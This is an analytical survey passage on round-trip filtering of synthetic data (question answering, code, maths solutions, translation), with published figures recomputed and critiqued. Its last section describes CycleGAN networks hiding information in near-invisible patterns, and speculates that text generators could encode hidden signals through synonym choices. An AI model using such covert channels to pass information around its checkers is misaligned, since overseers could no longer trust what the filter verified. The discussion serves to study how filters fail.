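Source2Synth had a very different pass rate in its original setting. Lupidi and colleagues used 4,000 tables from WikiSQL, which contains fairly simple tables and queries. For each table, a model picked a fact, such as which country had the most arrivals in 2012. It wrote a query for that fact, ran the query to get the answer and wrote a matching question.

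Lupidi and colleagues split the examples in half and trained a model on one half without filtering it. The model then tried each question in the other half three times, and an example stayed in the data if any attempt gave the original answer. Of the table questions, 27% passed. In the FALCON test, only 6 of 181 pairs (3.3%) passed.

Several differences could explain the gap. Lupidi and colleagues used a 16-billion-parameter model for tables. Lee and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and suggest that the method doesn't carry over well to smaller models. FALCON's queries are also more complex and often combine several tables. Lupidi and colleagues compared answers, so a differently written query could still succeed, whereas Lee and colleagues require the model to reproduce the example but don't specify what counts as reproducing it.

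Allowing several attempts raises recall but makes the test easier for bad pairs too. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)³.

Suppose a good pair has a 50% chance of passing each attempt and a bad pair has a 10% chance. If a pair needs to pass only one of three independent attempts, 87.5% of good pairs and 27.1% of bad ones get through, and the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 5 to 3.2. Requiring a majority of attempts to agree, as *MatVerse* did, would raise the ratio instead.

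Source2Synth also makes questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. For example, it joins a question whose answer is Apollo 11 to one about who commanded Apollo 11, which gives "Who commanded the spaceflight that first landed people on the Moon?" The trained model has to rewrite the first question without seeing it. Source2Synth keeps the example if the new combined question still leads to the original answer, even if the wording differs. Filtering removed only about 13% of these questions.

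Lupidi and colleagues report that the whole method outperformed fine-tuned baselines by 25.51% on WikiSQL and by 22.57% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need more than one document to answer.

### Round-trip correctness for program code

Allamanis and colleagues applied the same idea to general program code. They graded models with a score called round-trip correctness, which averages over several round trips. In their main experiments, the score is the share of rebuilt versions that pass all the tests.

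One of their examples comes from a Python function that returns items from a list, skipping any that appeared recently. It keeps the latest items in a "window" of fixed size. The code in question checks whether the window is full and, if so, reduces the count for the oldest item. Google's Gemini Pro described this code three times and rebuilt it from each description:

- One description explained how to reduce the count but left out the check for a full window. The rebuilt code tried to remove an item straight away, which causes an error when the window is still empty.
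- Another included the check and referred to discarding the oldest item. The rebuilt code removed that item, although the original only read it. The tests still passed, because the window drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives.
- The last was simply wrong, and so was the code that the model built from it.

Round-trip correctness is therefore 1/3. Used as a filter, the test would keep the one description that captured the logic, even though the code rebuilt from it differs from the original. Word overlap might have favoured the description that left out the check, since the code rebuilt from it was otherwise closer to the original.

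The measure worked well for grading models. Across seven models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with their usual HumanEval scores, which come from human-written descriptions. This supports using its average over many problems, but filtering depends on how often the test is right about a single description, which the correlation doesn't show.

Allamanis and colleagues also tested code edits, such as bug fixes. They had no unit tests for these and used exact match. Gemini Nano 2 recovered 5.2% of the edits and Gemini Pro 12.9%, but their BLEU scores were almost the same, at 72.3 and 73.7. An edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so even a model that changes nothing gets a high word-overlap score.

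The edits came from real code reviews, with the reviewer's comment as the human description. In one case, the programmer had replaced the name "localhost" with a numerical address, but the comment asked for a check that another program had finished. All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions led back to the exact edit, while the human comment did not. A round trip can therefore find mismatched pairs in human-written or automatically collected data.

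The round trip can also serve as a training objective, but giving it too much weight can make the generated code worse. In *Natural Language to Code Using Transformers*, Kusupati and Ailavarapu (2022) trained one model to turn code into text and another to recover the code. With a small weight on recovery, the BLEU score of the generated code rose from 16.57 to 16.99. At ten times that weight it fell to 12.21, and at fifty times to 10.63. Learning to recover code from a model's own text therefore differs from learning to write code from human descriptions.

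### When the surrounding code gives the answer away

The checker's input usually includes the code around the missing part, because the rebuilt version has to fit into the same program. That context can make the description unnecessary. Allamanis and colleagues give the example of a function named "is_palindrome", which takes text and returns true or false. From the name alone, most code models can predict that it should check whether the text reads the same backwards.

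Suppose the checker gets ten attempts with each description below when the function has its real name, and ten more when it is renamed "f". The numbers are invented.

| Description | Successes with the real name | Successes with the name "f" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Checks whether the text reads the same backwards" | 10 | 10 |
| "Processes the text and returns a result" | 9 | 0 |
| None ("TODO: Implement.") | 9 | 0 |

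When the real name is shown, a filter that requires six successes would keep both the good description and the useless one. The lift, which is the success rate with a description minus the rate without one, is 0.1 for the good description and 0 for the useless one. When the name is hidden, the lift is 1 for the good description and still 0 for the useless one.

A low lift does not prove that a description is bad. The sentence about reading backwards is equally good in both columns, but it adds almost nothing when the real name is visible. A filter that required a lift of 0.5 would discard it and many other good descriptions of simple code. Hiding the name works better here, because the lift then reflects whether the description contains the necessary information. The developer can restore the real name before running the tests.

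Models with similar raw success rates can differ in how much their descriptions help. In published HumanEval results, Gemini Nano 2 and a version of Google's PaLM 2 had almost the same round-trip correctness, but Gemini's lift was 3.7 points and PaLM 2's was 9.8. Another version of PaLM 2 had a lift of −0.2, so its descriptions were no more helpful than an empty instruction.

In 58 open-source projects, lift averaged 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro, higher than on HumanEval. Allamanis and colleagues think HumanEval's informative function names may explain the difference.

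They also limited descriptions to 128 characters, so that a model had to summarise the code and couldn't gain an advantage by writing more. The limit makes it harder to copy long code into the description, but some of their passages were only 32 characters long and could be copied in full. A filter for short code would need a separate check for copying.

### PrivCode++ and a filter that compares descriptions

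PrivCode++ uses a filter with the same name in a system for protecting private code. A small model learns from the private data under differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single example can affect the result. It then generates 50,000 new pieces of code, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes an instruction for each. The pairs that pass the filter are used to train a larger model.

An execution filter removes code that fails to compile or run. A second filter has a model summarise the remaining code and compares each summary with the instruction. If their meanings differ too much, the filter discards the instruction and its code.

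Liu and colleagues use the term "round-trip filter" for a check that compares two descriptions of the same code, the instruction and the summary, without rebuilding the code. In the main experiments, the same Llama model wrote both descriptions. If it makes the same mistake about the code in both, they will match and the pair will pass.

The predecessor, *PrivCode* (2025), already had the prompts and generated code from them. Comparing a summary of that code with the prompt it came from would complete a round trip. *PrivCode* avoids comparing the generated code with the original private code because that would leak information about the private code.

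Liu and colleagues report how many of the 50,000 pairs each filter removed. They give counts for PrivCode++ and two simpler versions of the generator, one with a guidance component first trained on public code and one without such a component. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Generator | Removed by execution | Removed by comparing descriptions | Share of running code removed by the comparison | Pairs left |
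| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrivCode++ | 17,190 (34.38%) | 2,955 (5.91%) | 9.0% | 29,855 |
| Guidance from public code | 28,590 (57.18%) | 9,228 (18.46%) | 43.1% | 12,182 |
| No guidance | 46,817 (93.63%) | 1,097 (2.19%) | 34.5% | 2,086 |

The published percentages are shares of all 50,000 pairs, which makes the comparison filter seem to remove the least from the generator without guidance, at 2.19%. But only 3,183 of that generator's programs ran, and the filter removed more than a third of them. Liu and colleagues write that PrivCode++ lost a smaller share than the alternatives under both filters. This is wrong for the published percentages, since the comparison filter removed 5.91% of PrivCode++'s pairs, but correct as a share of the code that reached that filter.

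These counts don't show whether the filter removed the right pairs, because no one judged a sample of them. There is indirect evidence that the filter matters. When an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that summarised the code, all eight reported scores on the HumanEval and MBPP coding benchmarks fell, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. The same replacement for the model that wrote the instructions lowered scores by at most 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues consider both effects small, and they don't report a result without the comparison filter.

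### Faulty programs with accurate descriptions

All these filters test whether a description matches a program, but a program with a bug can still have an accurate description. For example, a function meant to calculate an average might divide the total by one less than the number of values, so that it returns 6 instead of 4 for the values 2, 4 and 6.

If the generator describes the code literally, it may write "add the numbers and divide by one less than how many there are". The checker will then reproduce the bug. Both programs return 6, so the pair passes. If the generator instead writes "calculate the average", a competent checker will write correct code that returns 4, and the filter will discard the pair. The round trip can therefore catch a bug when the description gives the code's purpose, but not when it lists the steps.

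Allamanis and colleagues found that models often described low-level operations instead of the underlying logic, especially for short code. A strict filter may favor such descriptions, since a list of steps is easier to turn back into the same program than a statement of purpose is.

The pair with the literal description still has some value, because the code does what the instruction asks. The greater danger is a natural request paired with faulty code. The filter can keep such a pair if the checker makes the same mistake as the original program, or if the tests miss the bug. Suppose another averaging function works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one, and no test uses an empty list. Given the instruction to calculate an average, the checker might write a version that handles empty lists. Both versions pass the tests, so the filter keeps the pair, and the faulty original goes into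 the training data instead of the checker's version.

Database queries can have the same problem. A query that adds up football players' shirt numbers will run, but its result is meaningless. A model can still describe it accurately as a question about the total, and the checker will easily recover the query from that description. FALCON therefore ends with a separate prompt that asks whether the query makes sense and whether a person would ask the question. The execution filter in PrivCode++ would catch only the averaging function that crashes, and only if it ran that function on an empty list.

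## Model-written solutions from which the question is inferred again

A written solution to a maths or science problem can't be run to compare its behaviour with an original, as a rebuilt program can. To check such solutions, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) have a model infer the question from the solution alone. A judge, usually the same model, then decides whether the inferred question matches the real one.

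The question is given, a model writes a solution, and a model then infers the question from that solution as a check. If the pair goes into training, the model-written solution is the target, as in self-distillation.

The checker's task is also easier than in question answering, where it had to find the answer itself, because a model can often tell which problem a solution addresses without being able to solve it. Cycle-Instruct, by Shen and colleagues, similarly recovers real questions from generated answers, but compares the recovered questions with the originals by embedding distance.

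### A test of relevance

The table shows three solutions that a model might write for an invented question: "A coat costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25%, then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the coat cost now?" The first cut brings the price to £60 and the second to £54.

| Generated solution | Likely inferred question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A 25% cut brings the £80 coat down to £60. A further 10% cut takes off £6, which leaves £56." | What does an £80 coat cost after a 25% cut and a further 10% cut? | Kept, although the answer is wrong |
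| "A 25% cut takes £20 off the £80 coat, and a further 10% cut takes off £6, so the buyer saves £26." | How much does a buyer save on an £80 coat after both cuts? | Discarded, although the working is correct |
| "£54" | How much does it cost? | Probably discarded, although the answer is right |

The solution that ends in £56 contains a subtraction error, but this does not affect the inferred question. The solution about savings has no such error, but the model misread what the question asked for. So the check tests whether a solution is relevant, and a separate check has to test whether it is correct. Many models begin a solution by restating the problem, which lets the checker copy the question back however bad the rest of the solution is.

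To compare the questions, Lee and Liang show the judge only the real question and the inferred one. Nie and colleagues also show it the answer and tell it to consider whether that answer covers what the question asked, so their judge can reach a verdict without using the inferred question.

### How well the UQ checks find correct answers

UQ is a benchmark of 500 questions that nobody had answered on the Stack Exchange websites. Because no one knows the right answers, Nie and colleagues built automatic validators to discard bad answers before people review the rest. Their main validator runs three checks in sequence. A model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the original, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is completely correct. In the standard version, each check runs three times and the answer must pass every time.

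To measure precision, they took 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and had five models answer 100 each. The published percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were correct. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The last column is the ratio of the pass rates for correct and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures.

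| Validator | Precision | Recall | r/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain "is this correct?" prompt | 20.7% | 78.5% | 1.7 |
| Detailed correctness prompt | 22.0% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| Detailed correctness prompt, reconsidered over three rounds | 28.2% | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| Cascade, one iteration | 24.0% | 42.0% | 2.1 |
| Cascade, three iterations | 31.0% | 34.4% | 3.0 |
| Cascade, five iterations | 26.2% | 25.4% | 2.4 |
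| Cascade, three iterations, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must agree | 40.0% | 24.6% | 4.5 |

The 40% in the last row is the highest precision any validator reached, so even the best one accepted more wrong answers than correct ones. The low base rate explains much of this. With the same ratio of 3.0, a cascade that started with 60% correct answers instead of 13% would reach a precision of 82%.

More iterations did not always help. The o3 cascade accepted 22 correct answers and 49 wrong ones with three iterations, and 16 correct and 45 wrong with five. The stricter version therefore had lower precision, though a difference of a few answers could be chance.

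Nie and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, which reaches 85.4% for the two-model cascade. This figure is misleading because a validator that rejected every answer would score 87%.

They tested the correctness check and the fact check each on its own, but not question inference. The closest comparison is between the correctness prompt alone and the one-iteration cascade, which runs question inference and the fact check before that prompt.

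| Judge | Correctness check alone (precision / recall) | With both earlier checks (precision / recall) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.9% / 92.3% | 14.8% / 86.2% |
| o3-mini | 15.2% / 98.5% | 16.1% / 93.9% |
| o3 | 22.0% / 50.0% | 24.0% / 42.0% |

The two extra checks lowered each judge's recall by 5 to 8 points. Precision rose by 2.0 points for o3 and 0.9 for o3-mini, and did not improve for Claude. Question inference can account for only part of these small gains, so the evidence that it adds anything to a correctness check is weak.

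Question inference may be more useful when the generator often misreads questions. On the unsolved questions, answers from weaker models such as GPT-4o failed this check more often than answers from o3-pro, very few of which failed. Only 75 of o3-pro's 500 answers passed the whole cascade, so the fact and correctness checks must have rejected most of the others.

The cascade accepted at least one answer to 144 of the unsolved questions. By September 2025, reviewers had checked the answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to 10 (11%). The true share may be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right. One common fault was a reference to a nonexistent publication. Inferring the question from the answer would not expose this, and the judges could not search the web for the reference.

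### Judging one's own answers

A model that checks its own solutions may accept too many of them. Nie and colleagues measured this bias as the share of answers a judge accepted minus the share that were correct. With simple prompts, all the models they tested overrated answers. Gemini favoured its own answers over those of other models, OpenAI's models overrated answers from one another, and Claude overrated answers from every model. The bias was smaller for o3 than for the weaker o3-mini, but it did not disappear.

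The three-iteration o3 cascade removed most of the overrating, including the preference for other OpenAI models. However, a judge can have almost no bias on this measure and still make many mistakes. The cascade accepted 14% of the answers, and 13% were correct, so it overrated them by only about one point. Yet 49 of the 71 answers it accepted were wrong. The bias was small because the cascade rejected roughly as many correct answers as it accepted wrong ones.

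Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the questions correctly than o3, but o3 was better at judging answers, so a developer who wants a separate judge can't choose one by how well it answers alone.

### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang turned this kind of cascade into a way of making training data. They wanted to know whether a model that had already gone through extensive training could improve further with no known answers, no stronger model and no tools. They took 53,125 maths questions, 26,041 science questions and 9,168 coding questions from OpenThoughts, a public dataset, and ignored the solutions that came with them. The method then has four steps:

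1. The model writes n solutions to each question. The developer removes incomplete ones.
2. The same model checks each solution by inferring the question, looking for factual errors and judging correctness.
3. Each check runs v times, and a solution passes only if all 3v verdicts are positive.
4. For each question, the first solution that passes goes into the training data, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the result.

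The main setting is n = 8 and v = 5, so a solution needs 15 positive verdicts to pass. Each round of question inference takes two model calls, one to infer the question and one to compare it with the original. Checking a solution therefore takes up to 20 calls, and each question takes up to 168, including the eight that write its solutions.

The two numbers depend on each other. Suppose a correct solution gets a positive verdict 95% of the time and the verdicts are independent. It passes all 15 with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With one solution per question, the filter would lose more than half of the questions the model had solved. With eight correct solutions, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time.

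As in Source2Synth, extra attempts also let more bad pairs through. If the model cannot solve a question and each wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of eight attempts will pass 34% of the time.

### What the filter added

The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Lee and Liang kept two recent mathematics competitions, AIME26 and HMMT, out of training and model selection. They had the model answer each competition's problems ten times and averaged the scores.

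| Training data for Qwen3-4B | AIME26 | HMMT | Mean gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 59.3 | 39.3 | – |
| Solutions without a filter | 62.3 | 41.0 | +2.4 |
| Solutions that passed a plain correctness prompt | 64.7 | 43.7 | +4.9 |
| Solutions that passed the full cascade | 69.3 | 46.0 | +8.4 |

The extra 3.5 points could come from the question-inference stage, but they could also come from the cascade's fact check, its much more detailed correctness prompt, or its requirement of 15 positive verdicts where the plain prompt requires five. In the UQ tests, replacing the plain prompt with a detailed one cut o3's recall from 78.5% to 50.0%, so the wording alone can make a filter much stricter.

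The advantage is also small in absolute terms. If each test had 30 problems, which is consistent with the scores, 3.5 points amount to about two more problems solved out of 60. Lee and Liang also found that keeping every solution that passed the cascade, instead of only the first for each question, lowered the mean gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points, as much as using the plain prompt did.

The filter helped less on the four maths benchmarks used for model selection. The cascade raised the average score by 5.0 points and unfiltered solutions raised it by 3.8, so filtering added 1.2 points, compared with 6.0 on AIME26 and HMMT. Much of that 6.0-point gain comes from one increase on AIME26, where raising v from 3 to 5 with eight solutions per question improved the score from 61.0 to 69.3.

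Coding gives the strongest evidence that some filter is necessary. On two later sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, training on unfiltered solutions lowered the scores from 45.1 to 43.0 and from 37.5 to 36.4, whereas filtering with the full cascade raised them to 49.0 and 41.9. Unfiltered solutions improved the model in maths and science, perhaps partly because Lee and Liang had already removed incomplete ones.

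More computation did not always help much in coding. One solution per question with v = 3 gave scores of 49.3 and 41.4, almost the same as eight solutions with v = 5. Training with a weaker filter could still do harm, since four solutions with v = 1 left the model slightly worse than before.

The next table shows the mean gain across two tests in each subject for three sizes of Qwen3, all with eight solutions and v = 5.

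| Parameters | Maths | Science | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| 4 billion | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| 8 billion | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but these are sums over two tests.

The smallest model's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, rose from 16.7 to 26.4. Random guessing would score 25, so the model may mainly have learned to finish its answers in the expected format. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 12.3 to 11.4.

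Lee and Liang do not report how many solutions passed each check, so the number that question inference removed is unknown. The filter's precision and recall are also unknown.

### Better use of existing ability

Lee and Liang also tried the cascade without training. For each test problem, the model wrote up to eight solutions and returned one that passed. With the cascade, Qwen3-4B scored 68.0 on AIME26 and 45.3 on HMMT, close to the trained model's 69.3 and 46.0. The trained model needs one call per problem instead of up to 168, which is the method's main practical advantage. Like this use of the cascade, CCQA (2025) regenerates questions at answer time.

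The similar scores suggest that training mostly taught the model to give answers on the first attempt that it could already find by trying several times and checking. *Phantom Gains* (2026) supports this interpretation, although it did not test question inference. The paper compared ways of selecting maths solutions for training, using the same questions and amount of data for each.

It then looked at problems that the original model had rarely or never solved. Training on the model's own solutions led to progress on at most two of these problems, compared with 8 to 11 after training on a stronger model's solutions. This was true whether the filter used the model's own majority vote or the known answer. A better filter would have made little difference here, because the model wrote too few correct solutions for any filter to select.

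### Problems turned around

A round trip can test correctness more directly if the developer reverses the problem itself. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple sum. John has 3 apples and Emma has 2, so they have 5 together. The reversed problem says that they have 5 together and Emma has 2, and asks how many John has. The answer is 3, which matches the original. If the reversed problem gave the total as 6 by mistake, the answer would be 4, and the mismatch with John's original 3 apples would reveal the error.

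Their method, RevThink, uses a large teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to make training data for a smaller student. It starts with questions that have known answers:

1. The teacher solves the original question. Only solutions that reach the known answer stay in the data.
2. The teacher writes a reversed question from the original question and its answer.
3. The teacher solves the reversed question without seeing the original.
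4. The teacher compares everything and rejects the example if the reversed solution conflicts with the original question.

The student simultaneously learns to solve the original question, write the reversed question and solve the reversed question. At test time, it only solves the question it is given.

The known answer protects the original solutions from shared errors. The reversed questions and their solutions have less protection because the teacher writes the question, solves it and judges the result. Some good questions will also fail because they are hard to reverse. For example, 17 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, but so do infinitely many other numbers, so a reversed question that asks for the original number has no single answer. Chen and colleagues found no significant gain in number theory and suggest that such problems are harder to reverse.

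The table gives average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks, two of them in maths. Answer augmentation is the strongest alternative on average. In it, the teacher writes a second correct solution to each question instead of a reversed problem.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| Teacher's correct solutions | 56.1 | 54.7 |
| Answer augmentation | 57.5 | 56.7 |
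| RevThink | 63.2 | 61.2 |

About half of RevThink's lead over answer augmentation comes from a single benchmark for each student model. Mistral's score on questions about dates rose from 49.1 to 70.4, and Gemma's score on problems with tables rose from 65.9 to 84.7. The difference was small in maths, where reversing a problem seems most natural. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Mistral gained 1.8 points and Gemma lost 0.2.

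Chen and colleagues tested which training tasks mattered. Training the student only to solve reversed questions gave the worst results and could leave it worse than before training, probably because those questions differ from the test questions. Training it to write reversed questions as well as solve the original ones helped, and combining all three tasks worked best. These experiments did not remove the consistency filter, so the improvement may come entirely from the extra training tasks.

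A newer method relies less on the filter. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that RevThink keeps only teacher-approved examples, which may exclude hard cases that would help the student on unfamiliar problems. Their own method also relies on a model's approval. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, turns each maths problem into three new ones. The first swaps a known quantity with the unknown, the second starts from an intermediate result, and the third requires finding the mistake in a faulty solution.

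DeepSeek-R1 then solves each new problem, rereads its solution and judges, yes or no, whether the answer fits the question. This judgment does not require a comparison with the original problem, so it is a correctness check rather than a round-trip filter.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the new problems and some ordinary ones, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured correct and shorter answers. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests, including a set of reversed problems that they made themselves.

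| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 64.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 82.0 | 84.7 |

Fine-tuning on the filtered data helped the weakest model most. It slightly lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, whose gain came entirely from reinforcement learning. The paper gives a starting average of 87.4 for the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, but the model's four starting scores average 86.8, so its final score of 87.9 is a gain of about 1.2 points rather than 0.5.

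The reinforcement learning used additional ordinary maths problems, and the comparison of training stages includes no model trained without the reversed problems. It is therefore unclear how much of the final gain came from reversing problems, and the effect of DeepSeek-R1's check is unknown.

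## Which errors survive a round trip and which good pairs are lost

Every use of the round trip so far has let some bad pairs through and discarded some good ones. In the sample that Alberti and colleagues inspected, only 39% of the question-answer pairs that passed were correct, as were 16% of those that failed. Bad pairs pass for at least six reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Mistakes that cancel out

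Suppose an English-to-German model swaps the German words for left and right, so it translates "Turn left" as "Biegen Sie rechts ab" ("Turn right"). If the model that checks it makes the same swap, it will translate the German back as "Turn left". Every sentence about left and right will come back unchanged even though its German translation is wrong.

No comparison rule can catch this, however strict it is. To see why, start with a correct generator f and checker g, and let σ be any rule that swaps the possible outputs around without merging two of them. Its inverse, σ⁻¹, swaps them back. Now build a second generator and checker that use the swapped outputs:

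f′(x) = σ(f(x)) and g′(y) = g(σ⁻¹(y)).

On a round trip, the two swaps cancel:

g′(f′(x)) = g(σ⁻¹(σ(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).

The second pair of models returns the same text as the first, so both get the same score on every sentence. There are 24 ways to match the German words for left, right, up and down to the four English ones. All 24 give a perfect round trip, but only one is correct.

Image models have the same problem. *Steganography GAN* (2020) explains that a network trained only to produce realistic images of zebras could match a given horse to any zebra. Developers therefore add a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the network if a second network can't recover the original horse from the zebra. This rules out mappings that lose information, but it can't identify which of the remaining mappings is right.

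Human-made training pairs can guard against two models that both swap the German words for "left" and "right", because a single pair that matches "left" with "links" contradicts the swap. Both models may still mistranslate a word that is rare or wrong in the human data. Models that learned from the same text are especially likely to share such mistakes, and many filters use one model in both roles. Real shared errors are usually narrower than a complete swap. In one pair that passed PAQ's filter, for example, both models treated a basketball player's shirt number as the number of jerseys he had.

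### Copies and word-for-word translations

A generator that copies its input gets a perfect score if the checker copies it back, and a word-for-word translation can do almost as well. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives the example of "tit for tat", which an online system translated into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat". The Portuguese is meaningless, but the system translated it back perfectly.

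Somers tested whether people who can't read the target language could use round trips to choose between free translation systems. He had five systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translate them back. The BLEU scores of the translations and the round trips had a correlation of −0.04, so the round trip gave no useful indication of quality. Round trips often scored higher than the translations, especially when the translations were poor.

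He attributes this to these systems falling back on word-by-word translation when they couldn't analyse a sentence. The round trip then tended to restore the original words, even if the resulting sentence made no sense. The output of one round trip began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It still scored 0.59 because about two thirds of the original words had returned.

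In a second experiment, he compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The easy texts had better translations, but both groups had about the same round-trip scores. Van Zaanen and Zwarts (2006), in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, also concluded that round trips can't measure translation quality, even when they use several systems.

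BLEU was part of the problem, since a different word-based score that gives somewhat lower scores to sentences with scrambled word order had a correlation of about 0.6 in both of Somers's experiments. He also warned that all his results relied on automatic scores and that human ratings might change the conclusion. Moon and colleagues returned to the question in 2020 with human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems. They translated each system's output back with eight checkers and compared the results with the original using BLEU and two embedding scores, SBERT and BERTScore. The table shows the correlation between the systems' scores and the human ratings for five of the checkers, where 1 is perfect.

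| Checker | Checker's own BLEU | Round-trip BLEU | SBERT | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 47.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft | 42.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Facebook | 42.2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Moon's model, 100,000 training steps | 39.0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Moon's model, 10,000 training steps | 31.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

For English to German, SBERT worked well even with the weakest checker, while round-trip BLEU depended heavily on the checker's quality. But this was one of the best cases. For English to Chinese, the correlation was 0.26 with SBERT and −0.60 with BLEU, so systems with higher round-trip BLEU tended to be worse. BLEU's correlation was also negative for Czech and Lithuanian. All of these were neural systems, so the problem Somers found remained with newer technology, though the cause may be different.

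The most recent work is more optimistic. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, cite Moon's study and a 2023 study by Zhuo and colleagues as evidence that neural translators no longer have the copying problem. They used round trips to test six versions of current language models in seven languages, and another language model judged whether the meaning had survived. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, where people compare models' answers.

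This is encouraging for ranking models, but six is a small number, and a filter has to accept or reject individual pairs. A model that is good on average can still copy a sentence or translate an idiom literally. Weak models still copy. Bathla and colleagues found that 22% of a small model's "translations" into Odia were copies of the English.

### Checkers that repair the damage

A checker can sometimes reconstruct the original even when the generator has left part of it out. Moon and colleagues describe an example in which translation shortened "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and back-translation restored the full name, so the round trip matched the original exactly despite the omission.

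They suspect that repairs like this explain why some checkers worked better than others, though they did not count the repairs. Microsoft's and Facebook's systems translated almost equally well, but round-trip scores from Microsoft's agreed better with human ratings. Microsoft's scores also varied more from system to system, as one would expect if its checker left more mistakes unrepaired.

*Lost in Translationese?* (2023) cites research in which translating a text into another language and back helped to correct grammatical errors under some conditions. A stronger model may therefore be a worse checker if it is better at guessing what a faulty text was meant to say. Google's system had the highest BLEU of the eight, but its round-trip scores agreed with human ratings slightly less well than Microsoft's.

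Skorobogat and colleagues report that current language models mostly reproduce awkward phrasing when told to translate faithfully. Giving the checker the same instruction might stop it from polishing clumsy sentences, but may not stop it from filling in a famous name.

### Faults in the given side

A round trip is checked against the side it started from, so it can't detect an error that was already there. For example, it can't detect a bug in a program when the description accurately states what the buggy program does.

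The same can happen with synthetic records. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) generate texts such as clinical notes from a causal diagram, which shows how medical variables influence one another. Their system, CausalSynth, draws a set of values, such as a temperature of 39°C, from the diagram. A language model writes a note that includes these values, and an extraction program reads them back. The note passes only if all the extracted values match the originals. The values are the given side, the note is the generated side and the extraction program is the checker.

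If the diagram is wrong, the values may describe patients who couldn't exist, and an accurate note about such a patient will still pass the filter. Cheng and colleagues tried to infer the diagram of an intensive-care benchmark from 1,000 data samples. The true diagram has 46 links, and the one they inferred with a standard method contained 12 errors. They acknowledge that their system's guarantees hold only if the diagram is right. Finding these errors would take a medical expert or better data, because rereading the notes only checks whether they match the values.

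### Qualities that the comparison ignores

German has a formal and an informal word for "you". A model translating "Could you send me the report?" for a business letter should write "Könnten Sie mir den Bericht schicken?". If it uses the informal "du", the German is unsuitable, but translating it back gives exactly the same English sentence.

In the notation above, if two possible outputs y₁ and y₂ satisfy g(y₁) = g(y₂), the filter must treat them alike. Even requiring an exact match can't separate them, because the checker has already removed the difference. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that awkward phrasing, the wrong level of formality and missing cultural nuance can disappear on the way back.

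The researchers tested this concern with 60 difficult English texts containing idioms, ambiguous words and changes of register. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, and the researchers concluded that round trips remain informative for such texts. But they scored both sets of texts by round trip, so the agreement shows only that the scores are consistent. It doesn't establish that the intermediate translations had the right tone.

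A comparison can also miss added claims. CausalSynth's extraction program searches only for the values on its list, so a clinical note that contained all of them could pass even if it also mentioned an invented penicillin allergy.

### Hidden signals in models trained together

CycleGAN, an image model, converts between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and maps. It trains one network, F, to turn a photograph x into a map and another, G, to turn a map y into a photograph. Training pushes the outputs to look realistic and also minimises the cycle-consistency loss

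‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu et al., 2017) reports that when the model was trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, F, which turns photographs into maps, hid information about the photograph in a fine pattern that people can barely see. A map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, but G, which turns maps back into photographs, can use this pattern to produce a much better reconstruction than the visible map would allow.

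Text could carry a hidden signal too. If a sentence offers ten choices between two equally good synonyms, a generator could use those choices to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 originals, and so encode details that the sentence doesn't state.

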